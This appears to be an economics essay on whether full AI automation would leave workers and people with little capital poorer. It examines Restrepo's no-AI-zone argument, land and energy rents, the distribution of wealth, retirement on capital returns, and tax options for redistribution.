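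The economist Anders Humlum cites a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs of AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 US firms. The number of entry-level staff at the firms that invested most in AI grew by 12 percent in the two years after the firms adopted it, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Firms that buy a lot of AI may have been growing anyway. They may also be taking business from competitors, who then hire less, and a comparison of firms would miss that.

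Labor's share of income, the statistic most relevant to the models above, has not collapsed. Economists disagree about whether it has fallen at all in recent decades. Trammell cites work by Joachim Hubmer that finds a decline in the United States, while Imas told Patel that the decline disappears in a study that keeps the accounting rules constant. Since economists cannot agree on the trend over thirty years, they will find it hard to detect the effect of two or three years of AI in the same figures.

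We can't tell from any of this what full automation would do, because the evidence all comes from an economy that still needs people almost everywhere. Trammell counts all the work that goes into a product, including the work of building the machines that make it. Even for computers and electronics, only about half of the value added along the US supply chain goes to capital, and that share has been very stable. In the models of Barnett and Restrepo, capital's share reaches 100 percent for everything people need, but no product has reached that level so far.

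## Could people fall back on an economy without AI?

Even if machines could make everything, people would still know how to farm, build houses and nurse the sick. Workers unhappy with their pay in the AI economy could, it seems, leave it and trade with one another as they did before, forming a no-AI zone. If everyone there could live as well as people did before AI, nobody would accept a job that paid less, so AI could not push wages below their old level.

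Restrepo's proof that AGI would not lower total wages relies on this idea. The proof is the strongest formal argument that workers as a group would not become poorer, and it holds even if nobody ever moves to the zone.

### Restrepo's proof

Suppose 10,000 workers produce 10,000 units of output a year before AGI. Restrepo's model has no land and no machinery apart from computers, so the workers receive all of the output, or 1 unit each. AGI then arrives with a vast amount of compute, and output rises to a million units. Could total wages fall to 8,000 units, or 0.8 per worker?

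Suppose total wages in the AI economy were 8,000 units, so that 100 workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce earned 80. If those 100 workers left to produce without AI, as before, they would make 100 units. The AI economy would lose only 80, because in a competitive market a worker's wage equals what she adds to output. Total output would therefore rise by 20 units. But this is impossible, because competitive markets already get as much output as possible from the available workers and compute. The same argument rules out any wage total below 10,000, which is what the whole workforce could make without AI.

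Let *V* be total wages before AGI, *W* total wages afterward, and *n* the fraction of workers who move to the zone. These workers produce *n* × *V* there and give up *n* × *W* outside it. Since the move cannot raise output, *W* must be at least *V*.

Competition between employers would bring this about. If workers cost 0.8 each, an employer could hire them, have them use the old methods and sell each worker's output for 1. Other employers would do the same, bidding up the wage until it was back at 1.

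Economists similarly argue that a country as a whole cannot lose by opening to trade, because it can always go back to making what it made before. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare robots to immigrants. Robots with the same skills as people, like immigrants with the same skills as natives, leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital for the larger workforce. If the robots' skills differ, people earn more in total, although those whose work the robots do best may earn less.

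Workers who leave the AI economy are also in a weaker position than a country that closes its borders to trade. The country keeps its farmland, mines, power stations and ports, but the workers take only what they own, which for many is nothing.

### Rebuilding the old economy on a small scale

The 100 workers can make 100 units on their own only if production has constant returns to scale, so that a hundredth of the workforce makes a hundredth of the output. Modern industry doesn't have constant returns at small sizes. One percent of the US workforce, about 1.7 million people, could grow food, build houses and run hospitals, but it could not make jet engines, computer chips and cancer drugs at anything like the old cost. Countries that small can be rich today because they import such things.

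If the zone produced only 60 percent as much per worker as the old economy did, the proof would guarantee workers only 60 percent of their old wages. The zone could buy chips and drugs from the AI economy, but it would have to sell something in return, in competition with machines. If all workers left together, they would keep the old economy's scale. But a competitive wage depends on how much output changes when one worker joins or leaves, so employers would not pay extra just because a mass departure would hurt them. To get that extra pay, workers would have to organize and threaten to leave together.

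A small zone would also struggle to keep up with the no-AI baseline, which rises every year because researchers around the world keep improving products and methods. A zone with a hundredth of the workforce would have only about a hundredth of the researchers. It could borrow ideas from outside, but an AI economy would have little reason to develop better tools for human workers.

Restrepo's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because his economy before AGI has no compute, while people today do much of their work on computers. To reproduce today's wages, the zone would need today's computers, and would have to pay as much for them as AI companies would. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a related criticism in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper. Workers may gain when an economy goes from no automation to complete automation, but the world is starting from partial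 automation, and it is unclear whether they would gain from there. Wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of people's work, and Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" than Restrepo does.

The proof also holds only if employers compete for workers. If a few companies employed nearly everyone and agreed not to bid against one another, a worker could add 1 unit to output and be paid only 0.8. In that case, somebody would have to set up the zone, which would require buildings, permits and enough savings to get through the first years. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that pay no longer reflects what workers contribute.

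Even if every assumption holds, a zone may be useless to the workers who lose. Suppose a bookkeeper and an electrician each earned 1 before AGI. Afterward the bookkeeper earns 0.3, while the electrician, whose skills the data centers need, earns 2. Together they earn 2.3 instead of 2, which is consistent with the proof. The bookkeeper would like to return to the old economy, but it needs electricians. In a zone the two of them would produce 2, and the electrician won't join for less than the 2 he earns outside, which leaves nothing for her. She could form a zone with other bookkeepers, but they would have no one to do electrical work.

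### Competing with machines for land

Restrepo also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Fradkin calls the idea that people could just recreate their own economy "ridiculous". Benzell compares it to the old notion that anyone can go to the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and points out that a powerful AI might need the wood first. He still gives a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

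Restrepo concedes the point about scarce inputs, but thinks it leaves limited scope for workers as a group to lose, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he says, wages plus the income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. If the people who left took their share of the land with them, the AI economy would lose what both their work and their land contributed, so their work and land together must earn at least what the group could produce alone. Restrepo argues that because people own land as well as their labor, AGI cannot make them collectively worse off.

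This may do little to help someone without land. Suppose output without AI is *L*^0.7 × *T*^0.3, where *L* is the number of workers and *T* is the amount of land. With 100 workers and 100 units of land, output is 100. Workers earn 70 of it, or 0.7 each, and landowners earn 30, which is a rent of 0.3 per unit. AI companies then offer to rent the land for 3 per unit to build data centers, factories and solar farms.

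Workers in a no-AI zone now have to pay 3 as well. They will rent land only up to the point where one more unit adds 3 to their output:

0.3 × (*L* / *T*)^0.7 = 3

With 100 workers, this gives about 3.7 units of land, less than 4 percent of what they used before. They produce about 37, pay 11 in rent and keep 26. Each worker has 0.26 instead of 0.7, a loss of 63 percent. Landowners as a group can earn 300, ten times their old income.

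Total human income has risen from 100 to about 326, even without counting any profits from AI, so Restrepo is right about people collectively. If each of the 100 workers owned one unit of land, each would have 3.26 instead of 1. If ten of them owned all the land, the average would still be 3.26, but the other ninety, including the median person, would each have 0.26 instead of 1. A no-AI zone would not help them, because its land costs as much as any other.

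If humans own the AI, this rent passes from some people to others. But if AIs own property themselves, humans receive the rent as income from the AI economy, and land may be one of the best things a person can own. The income lasts only until humans sell the land or lose it by force or law. Owners who sold to AIs early, when the rent was still 0.3, would miss most of the later increase. Once they had spent the proceeds, humans as a group would be left with the 26 that workers earn.

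Tools and buildings can cause the same problem as land. Benzell objects that Restrepo's model leaves out the shift of investment from equipment to robots, which lowers wages in Trammell's example. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with an exponent of one third on equipment, wages fall by 29 percent if robots become twice as productive. To keep wages from falling, technology that helps people would have to improve at least half as fast as robots. If robots became 20 percent more productive each year, that technology would have to improve by about 10 percent a year, far faster than workers have been used to.

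### Machines that multiply until wages fall

A shortage of land can lower wages even if nobody moves to a zone, as Barnett's formula implies. Trammell and Korinek cite earlier work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on inputs that are in fixed supply and hard to replace. Such an input eventually limits output, however many machines there are, and its share of income rises toward 100 percent, leaving a shrinking share for workers and owners of machines.

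The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), had already worked out how far wages could fall. His simplest model uses the formula

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

where *L* is labor by humans or intelligent machines, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output only 1.7-fold. Hanson doesn't include land by name, but a fixed supply of land would have this effect.

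While computers are expensive, nobody builds machines to replace workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once such a machine costs no more than its work is worth, investors build them until another would no longer pay for itself. Each additional machine lowers what both human and machine labor earn. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers. Wages don't fall this way in the first half of Restrepo's paper, because with constant returns each additional unit of compute eventually adds as much output as the one before it.

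Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years. Economic growth then rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, so the economy doubles every 18 months. After ten years, humans as a group would need less than 2 percent of total income to be as well off as they would have been without intelligent machines. But a worker's wage would have fallen to about 3 percent of its starting level, which could be too little to live on.

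Human incomes could still rise rapidly in this model if people kept a constant fraction of all capital, including claims on income from the machines. Wages could also recover if people insisted on other humans performing certain services. In Hanson's example, those services have an exponent of 0.05, wages rise with total output again, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

The wage collapse he describes happens only if computer prices keep falling and interest rates stay constant. If interest rates rose very rapidly, machines would have to earn more to be worth building, and wages would not fall as fast as computer prices. But a no-AI zone would then have to pay those higher rates to finance its own equipment.

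### How soon would land and energy run short?

Under Hanson's exponents, 23 percent of output goes to whatever is in short supply, far more than natural resources earn today. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 percent and report that it is not appreciably rising. The size of this share makes a large difference to workers who must rent. The table repeats the calculation for the no-AI zone with different rents, first with the exponent of 0.3 on land and then with 0.05, with technology unchanged.

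| Increase in rent | Wage compared with before, land exponent 0.3 | Wage compared with before, land exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 74% | 96% |
| 10-fold | 37% | 89% |
| 237-fold | 10% | 75% |

The last row corresponds to thirty years of 20 percent growth. If land kept a constant share of income while the economy grew 237-fold, the rent on each acre would also rise 237-fold. With a 5 percent share, workers would lose a quarter of their wages, which ordinary technical progress could make up for. But people in a no-AI zone would need farms and houses, which take up more land than most of what a modern economy produces, so the 0.3 column may describe some of their costs better.

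A small land share doesn't prevent very fast growth either. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a land share of 5 percent, full automation raises long-run growth more than tenfold. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would eventually produce growth of 20 percent a year, because each improvement also lets the economy build more machines. But if one robot of fixed ability can replace one worker, their formula implies that wages eventually stop growing, whereas they would have kept rising in the no-AI baseline. Wages stop growing because the number of robots grows as fast as output, so one more worker adds the same amount to output every year.

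Trammell and Korinek think hard resource limits are unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so they should not hold growth back permanently if there is enough energy to mine and refine them.

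This margin would shrink quickly at the growth rates that the retirement argument needs. Suppose that energy use is now one five-thousandth of that sunlight and grows as fast as output, and that solar panels supply all of it by turning a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity. After thirty years, the panels would cover about 6 percent of the world's land if growth were 10 percent a year, and about 80 percent if it were 20 percent, leaving the rest for farms and houses. The real figure could be much lower, because output may come to need less energy per dollar and nuclear plants or panels at sea could supply some of the energy. Still, rents would rise long before the land ran out. Energy shortages lasting a few years could also come much sooner, whenever companies build data centers faster than power plants.

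Thompson and colleagues point out that to restore Restrepo's result, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labor. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as fast as he assumes. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in the years around 2000 to 4 percent between 2015 and 2018, although AI chips have kept improving for longer. If computing power grew more slowly, machines would compete less with people for land and energy. But the economy would also grow more slowly, and humans would need a larger share of it to break even.

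## Who owns enough capital to live on?

Barnett and colleagues claim that even small holdings of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. In support, they point out that most families already have some assets, such as a retirement portfolio or a house. They don't say how small a holding would be enough, but a simple rule gives a rough estimate.

### How much does it take to retire?

Someone whose wealth *W* earns a yearly return *r* after inflation can spend *r* × *W* a year without reducing that wealth. Spending $40,000 a year requires $1 million at a 4 percent return, but only $200,000 at 20 percent. A 20 percent return is plausible if the economy grows by 20 percent a year and very unlikely if it grows by 3 percent, so the claim depends on fast growth.

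Her income then stays at $40,000 forever, while incomes on the no-AI baseline rise by about 2 percent a year. To keep up with the baseline, she has to reinvest two percentage points of her return and spend only the rest.

| Return | Wealth needed for a constant $40,000 | Wealth needed for $40,000 that rises 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 | $500,000 |
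| 20% | $200,000 | $222,000 |

The return must also include any loss in the asset's value. An AI chip that brings in 30 percent of its price in a year but loses 25 percent of its value has earned its owner only 5 percent.

Someone with $10,000 earns $2,000 a year at a 20 percent return, which is not enough to retire on. If she reinvests the returns for fifteen years, the money grows to about $154,000 and can then pay her almost $31,000 a year. But she needs another source of income during those fifteen years.

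A few more years of wages can determine whether someone's savings last. Suppose two people each have $100,000 invested at a 20 percent annual return and spend $40,000 a year. The first loses her job today and runs out of money in the fourth year. The second keeps his job for four more years and lives on his wages, so his savings grow to $207,000, enough to support him indefinitely. Automation would cause both the high returns and the job losses, so many people may lose their jobs before they get four years of high returns.

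### What do Americans own?

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient to describe how unevenly Americans own capital. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. They put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from 0.83). They also report that about 25 percent of Americans have no net wealth and that 42 percent owned no stocks in 2022.

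The median American family has a net worth of $215,900, according to newer official figures from the survey behind the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households*. At a return of 20 percent, that would pay $43,000 a year, so the typical family seems to own just about enough to live on.

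However, much of this wealth is in houses. Two thirds of families own their home, and the median homeowner has $230,000 in home equity. Trammell and Patel consider an ordinary house a very poor way to share in the gains from an AI boom, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't compete for single-family homes around Kansas City. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The land is usually worth little, and the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house protects its owner against rising rents, but she would have to sell it or borrow against it to buy food.

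Stocks are a better claim, but fewer people have them. The share of families with any stocks, including those in retirement accounts, fell from 58 percent in 2022 to 56 percent in 2025. Half of these families held less than $77,400, which would pay about $15,000 a year at a 20 percent return. So 72 percent of all families had less than $77,400 in stocks, or none. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) gives a median holding of $12,600 for the bottom half in the 2022 survey.

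The new survey casts doubt on Trammell and Patel's figure for people with no net wealth. Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too* reports that median net worth in the poorest quarter of families was $1,700, down from $3,800 in 2022. So only about one family in eight had less than $1,700, and the share with nothing must be smaller. Trammell and Patel may be counting individuals rather than families, or leaving out assets such as cars. The discrepancy hardly affects the retirement argument, since $1,700 at a 20 percent return pays $340 a year.

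The poorer half of Americans holds 2.3 percent of household wealth, while the top 1 percent holds 32.5 percent, the most since records began in 1989 (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Suppose that the bottom half would have received 15 percent of all income without AI. If wages disappear and all wealth earns the same return, they would get only 2.3 percent, so the economy would have to be 6.5 times its no-AI size for them to receive as much as they would have without AI. That would take about 25 years of 10 percent growth, or 12 years of 20 percent growth. The bottom half owns just 1.1 percent of stocks and mutual funds (FRED, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026), so if only stocks pay off, the economy would have to be almost 14 times its no-AI size, which would take about 35 years at 10 percent growth or 16 years at 20 percent.

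### Ownership in poorer countries

Most people in the world own far less than the median American. The *World Inequality Report 2022*, by Chancel, Piketty, Saez and Zucman, estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own 2 percent of all wealth, or about $4,100 each after adjusting for local prices. Even if a smallholder with that much wealth earned 20 percent a year on his plot and house, he would have $820 a year, or about $2.25 a day, which is below the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day.

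Poorer countries might also lose the growth they could have expected without AI. Trammell and Patel note that over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The poorest countries had plenty of workers whose labor was poorly used, and could make that labor much more productive by importing equipment and know-how. If machines do all the work, abundant labor is no longer an advantage, and each country's income depends roughly on how much capital it already has per person.

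The no-AI baseline therefore rises faster for a country that was catching up. Over thirty years without AI, incomes would have more than quadrupled at 5 percent annual growth, but would not have doubled at 2 percent. A country with little capital could get richer in an AI economy and still end up much poorer than it would have been without AI.

Natural resources may help some countries. For example, American firms are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

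### Why would ownership become more concentrated?

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

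In the past, capital needed workers. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful to him than the first two. When rich people saved and bought more capital, its rate of return fell and other people's wages rose. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds strong evidence for the United States that capital does not easily replace labor.

If robots can do every job, another robot stays useful however many there are, because it doesn't need a human worker. Saving then no longer raises wages, and returns on capital need not fall. A family that saves more or invests better than others pulls further ahead every year, indefinitely. Over a very long time, almost everything would belong to the families that started out richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

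Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, partly because the fastest-growing companies often stay private. Founders, early employees and large investors own these companies, while ordinary savers mostly have to wait until the shares are listed. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology, which outsiders find hard to judge and the company can't explain in public without helping its competitors. If wealth becomes very concentrated, companies will have even less reason to list their shares, because small investors will have too little money to justify the effort.

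If wages no longer contributed to income and everyone owned a share of all capital in proportion to their present wealth, the US income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The Gini for stock ownership alone is above 0.9.

### Falling behind without becoming poor

Extreme inequality does not have to make anyone poor. Suppose two families each start with $1 million. One earns 20 percent a year and reinvests all of it, while the other earns 15 percent and spends half of its earnings. After thirty years the first family has $237 million and the second has less than $9 million, so the first is 27 times as rich. But the second family's yearly spending has risen from $75,000 to more than $650,000.

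A person who spends her entire return on capital can stay comfortable even as her share of the economy shrinks. If she has $200,000 that returns $40,000 a year, she can spend $40,000 every year for life. If the economy grows by 20 percent a year, after thirty years her share of it will be 1/237 of what it was at the start. She would still be worse off by then than someone whose $40,000 income had grown at the baseline rate to about $72,000.

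In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that what people can consume matters more than how they compare with others. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without aging in a world where other people own galaxies. But he worries that great wealth turns into political power, and he stresses that under free markets alone, people without capital or valuable labor would starve.

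In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labor's share of income would fall to zero. Capital's share could rise from 30 to 70 percent and then stop. For it to reach 100 percent, either people must have no advantage over machines in anything, or capital must keep growing without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its loss in value and reward savers for waiting, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value each year because better hardware keeps coming out. If savers want 3 percent on top, every additional machine has to earn 33 percent a year.

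This makes it less certain that labor's share of income will vanish, although obsolescence alone would not necessarily prevent that. Chips lose value quickly because the same money will buy a better one next year, and that improvement also raises the return on new investment. A shortage of land or energy seems more likely to stop the decline in labor's share.

If Albrecht is right, workers would have a good chance of gaining. If labor's share fell from 60 to 30 percent and stayed there, workers as a class would break even once the economy was twice as large as it would have been without AI, which would take about nine years at 10 percent growth. Those who could still find work would need no savings to be better off. Albrecht also objects that Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global progressive tax on capital, would lower wages for as long as people work.

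### If AIs own capital too

Trammell and Patel discuss rich families and charitable trusts as the future owners of capital, but hardly consider AIs. Mowshowitz criticizes this omission and doubts that humans would make sensible investment decisions in a world they no longer understand. If AIs are allowed to own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors.

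One reason to expect the same outcome, raised by a commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, is that new technology creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know earlier than humans which will be profitable. Trammell and Patel reply in effect that human investors could use AI advisers too, and that everyone with the same budget would get equally good advice. This helps human investors only if the advisers act in their clients' interests.

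Humans can lose most of their share this way and still become much richer. Suppose humans own 90 percent of all capital and AIs own 10 percent. Humans earn 20 percent a year on their capital and spend half of that income, while AIs earn 25 percent and reinvest all of it. After thirty years the human share falls to 16 percent, but humans own 17 times as much as before, compared with 1.8 times if their wealth had followed the no-AI baseline.

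Living on capital requires humans to own productive assets and keep them. If they sell their shares to pay for food and rent, or AIs talk them into bad investments, their capital can shrink in absolute terms. It also requires that AIs and governments do not seize human property.

### Could later generations end up poorer?

People born after full automation will have had no chance to save wages, so they will own only what others give them. Even today's young adults have saved little. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports that the median net worth of households headed by someone under 35 is $33,000, down 23 percent since 2022. For households headed by someone 75 or older, it is $504,000. At a 20 percent annual return, the median younger household would receive $6,600 a year and the median older one about $100,000.

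The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff studied this problem in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In their model, people live for two periods. They start out as unskilled workers and use part of their wages to build up skills and savings, which they live on in old age. Smart machines replace the young workers but make the skills and capital of the old more valuable.

When better machines arrive, the old gain, but the young earn less and so invest less in skills and equipment. The next generation starts out in an economy with less of both, which lowers its wages further. Eventually wages stop falling, but every later generation can be worse off than if the machines had never improved.

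A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the loss builds up. Suppose young workers earn 100 and always save the same fraction of it, and wages are proportional to the square root of what the previous generation saved. A new machine then cuts wages by 20 percent for any given amount of savings. The first generation earns 80 and so saves 20 percent less than its parents did, which lowers the second generation's wages to 72. The third earns 68, and wages gradually settle at 64, 36 percent below their original level.

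The result depends on old people using up their wealth instead of passing it on. If they gave some of their gains to their children, the children could invest more and the decline might never start. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that a government could prevent the decline by moving income between generations, so that everyone gains from the machines. Their model also assumes a single burst of progress, and technology that kept improving could raise wages again.

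Trammell and Patel expect many parents to transfer wealth to their children earlier, because otherwise people might be poor for most of their lives and very rich at the end. But parents without wealth would have none to transfer, and under full automation a family that spent its fortune would have almost no way of earning it back. A child's wealth would depend mainly on how much her parents owned per child and how much of it they gave away.

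### Insurance against losing work to robots

Robin Hanson has proposed that people buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs. Owners of AI companies would be well suited to sell it, because they would be very rich when they had to pay.

To set this up, a trustee could hold shares in a broad stock fund, then give them to the policyholder if robots take most jobs within, say, ten years, or return them to the seller if they don't. If both sides think the chance of a payout is 5 percent, a claim on $200,000 of shares should cost about $10,000. Someone with only $10,000 could buy this claim and, if robots took most jobs in time, receive the $200,000 of shares she would need to live on at a 20 percent return. Otherwise, she would lose her $10,000.

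The insurance is cheap only while people think the event is unlikely. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. At that probability, $10,000 buys only $30,000 of shares, which would pay $6,000 a year.

The policy also needs a clear trigger. If it pays only once half of all jobs have gone, a bookkeeper who loses her job early gets nothing for years. If AIs own most capital by then, a seller who promised money without setting shares aside might be unable to pay. Someone who can't spare $10,000 now can't buy much insurance, although a government or employer could buy it for her.

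### Can ordinary people buy shares in AI companies?

When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, an American saving for retirement could not directly buy shares in Elon Musk's xAI, but the sultan of Oman could. Ordinary investors could still own small parts of some AI developers indirectly. For example, Microsoft, whose shares anyone can buy, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

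Direct access to investments has widened somewhat. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the usual US workplace retirement accounts, to invest in private companies. In January 2026 two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed shares in Hong Kong. Trammell and Patel suggest going further by loosening the rules for listed companies and letting banks invest savings deposits more freely.

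Buying these shares doesn't guarantee large gains, because their price already reflects what investors expect. Suppose early investors buy into a company when it is worth $10 billion, and the public can buy in only once it is worth $1 trillion. The early investors have made 100 times their money. For the public to do as well, the company would have to reach $100 trillion, close to a year of current world output.

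Americans who own stocks already hold much of their wealth in them. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts stocks at 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. An AI boom therefore enriches households more than earlier booms did, and a crash would cost them more. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a large share of the future economy to take big risks, even though they will probably go broke. Someone who only wants a secure retirement should instead spread her money widely.

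Better access helps people least when they have little to invest. If a family with $1,700 put all of it into one AI company and the shares rose a hundredfold, it would have $170,000, still less than the $200,000 it needs to live on at a 20 percent return. The family would also have to keep paying rent until the shares rose.

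## Would governments or donors support people who own little?

A family with $1,700 and no wages would depend on what other people chose to give it. Korinek and Stiglitz have shown that the winners from AI could afford to compensate the losers if redistribution cost nothing. In practice, it has costs because taxes change how people save and invest, and governments often can't tell how much each person has lost. The winners must also be willing to pay or lack the power to refuse.

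### What could the US government pay?

Barnett and colleagues are optimistic because governments already support many people who don't work. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. They compare the future of adult work with the end of child labor. Families stopped sending children to work once machines made them rich enough to manage without the children's wages, and governments then outlawed the practice. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

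Current budget figures roughly support this, if revenue keeps pace. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) puts revenue in the ten months to July 2026 at $4,485 billion and spending at $6,284 billion, including $1,384 billion for Social Security, the public pension system. At that rate, a full year would bring in about $5.4 trillion, and spending on everything except Social Security would come to $5.9 trillion. If revenue grew tenfold, other spending stayed the same and the government stopped borrowing, it would have $48 trillion left, or $178,000 for each adult, assuming 270 million adults. If other spending doubled, $156,000 per adult would be left.

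But much of this revenue comes from wages. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) attributes about three quarters of federal tax revenue in 2023 to labor. Taxes withheld at the source, mostly from paychecks, have made up two thirds of all receipts since October, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*. Corporate income tax made up only 6 percent, and it raised 23 percent less than a year earlier despite the boom in AI investment. The fall may reflect changes in tax rules rather than in profits, but it shows that a boom doesn't automatically raise government revenue.

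If wages disappeared, all income would go to capital, which now receives about 40 percent. In an economy ten times as large, capital would then receive 25 times as much as today. If the quarter of revenue that doesn't come from labor also rose 25-fold, total revenue would be about six times its present level instead of ten. The table shows what would be left for each adult, again with other spending constant and no borrowing.

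| Growth in output | Taxes | Revenue compared with today | Left for each adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Revenue keeps pace with output | 10-fold | $178,000 |
| 10-fold | No wages, same tax rates on capital | 6-fold | $98,000 |
| 10-fold | No wages, half of the tax on capital escapes | 3-fold | $38,000 |
| 2-fold | No wages, same tax rates on capital | 1.2-fold | $2,000 |

If output grew tenfold, the government could pay people a good income even if it collected much less than Barnett and colleagues assume. But that growth would take about 24 years at 10 percent a year, or 13 years at 20 percent. If wages collapsed when output had only doubled, present tax rates would leave the government almost no money to replace the lost wages. To pay every adult $40,000 at that point, it would have to raise its tax rates on capital to about 2.6 times their present level.

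### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel expect such taxes to become easier to justify. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and enterprise, but they would no longer need that incentive when machines do the work. Many people also regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They think these changes should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts.

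Collecting the money would be harder. Capital already moves between countries more easily than people do, which is probably the main reason governments tax it less than wages. An owner can shift her capital abroad by building new machines there, without shipping the old ones. Suppose she has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year in both and reinvests it all in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the first after about eight years. At a 20 percent return, it takes just over two years. Firms now need skilled workers nearby, but robot factories could go almost anywhere, including international waters and eventually space.

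Countries would therefore be tempted to attract capital by undercutting one another's taxes. Today's tax havens stay small because they have few workers, and larger countries can put pressure on them. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American customers. If capital could produce without workers, a haven that attracted enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a capital tax would need strong international coordination just as coordination became harder. They hope that AI might help governments monitor one another and make commitments they can't break.

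Companies would have less reason to move if their contributions depended on where they sell their products. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports a proposal for large firms to give part of their stock-market value to a public fund, with the amount adjusted for their domestic sales. This could work well while people buy most of what the economy produces. It would raise much less if machines mostly supplied other machines.

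A capital tax would also slow growth, because an economy without workers grows by reinvesting its income. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and its owners reinvest everything, so that income rises from 100 to 23,738 in thirty years. If the government takes a quarter of all income each year and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to 15 percent and income reaches only 6,621, which is 72 percent less. The people who receive the money still get 1,655, about nine times the 181 that everyone together would have had without AI. Slower growth would therefore be a good reason to set the rate carefully, but it wouldn't justify leaving people with nothing.

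### Land, spending and inheritances

Land can't leave the country, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. The tax also reaches every owner, including an AI. But it can't take more than the whole rent, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it earned. Natural resources earn no more than about 5 percent of income, not counting the high value of urban land. After thirty years of 10 percent growth, humans as a group need about 10 percent of all income to break even, so taxing away the entire rent would provide only half of what they need. After thirty years of 20 percent growth, they need only 0.8 percent, and the same tax would raise more than six times that.

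In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption as wages decline. They explain that a constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whenever they spend. They would tax AI services that consumers buy, for example through a small charge on each token, the unit of text that a language model produces. They would exempt businesses, because a charge on every stage of production would make goods needlessly expensive. They would also leave computers and robots untaxed for now, since taxing AI hardware would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

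However, a tax on spending would collect little from owners who spend little. If an owner receives 1,000 and spends 50, a 25 percent tax on spending takes 12.50, while a 25 percent income tax takes 250. She will owe more if she spends the rest, but she can wait a long time, and a later government may lower the rate. In the meantime, she keeps whatever power comes with owning the capital. For this reason, Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, despite its effect on growth.

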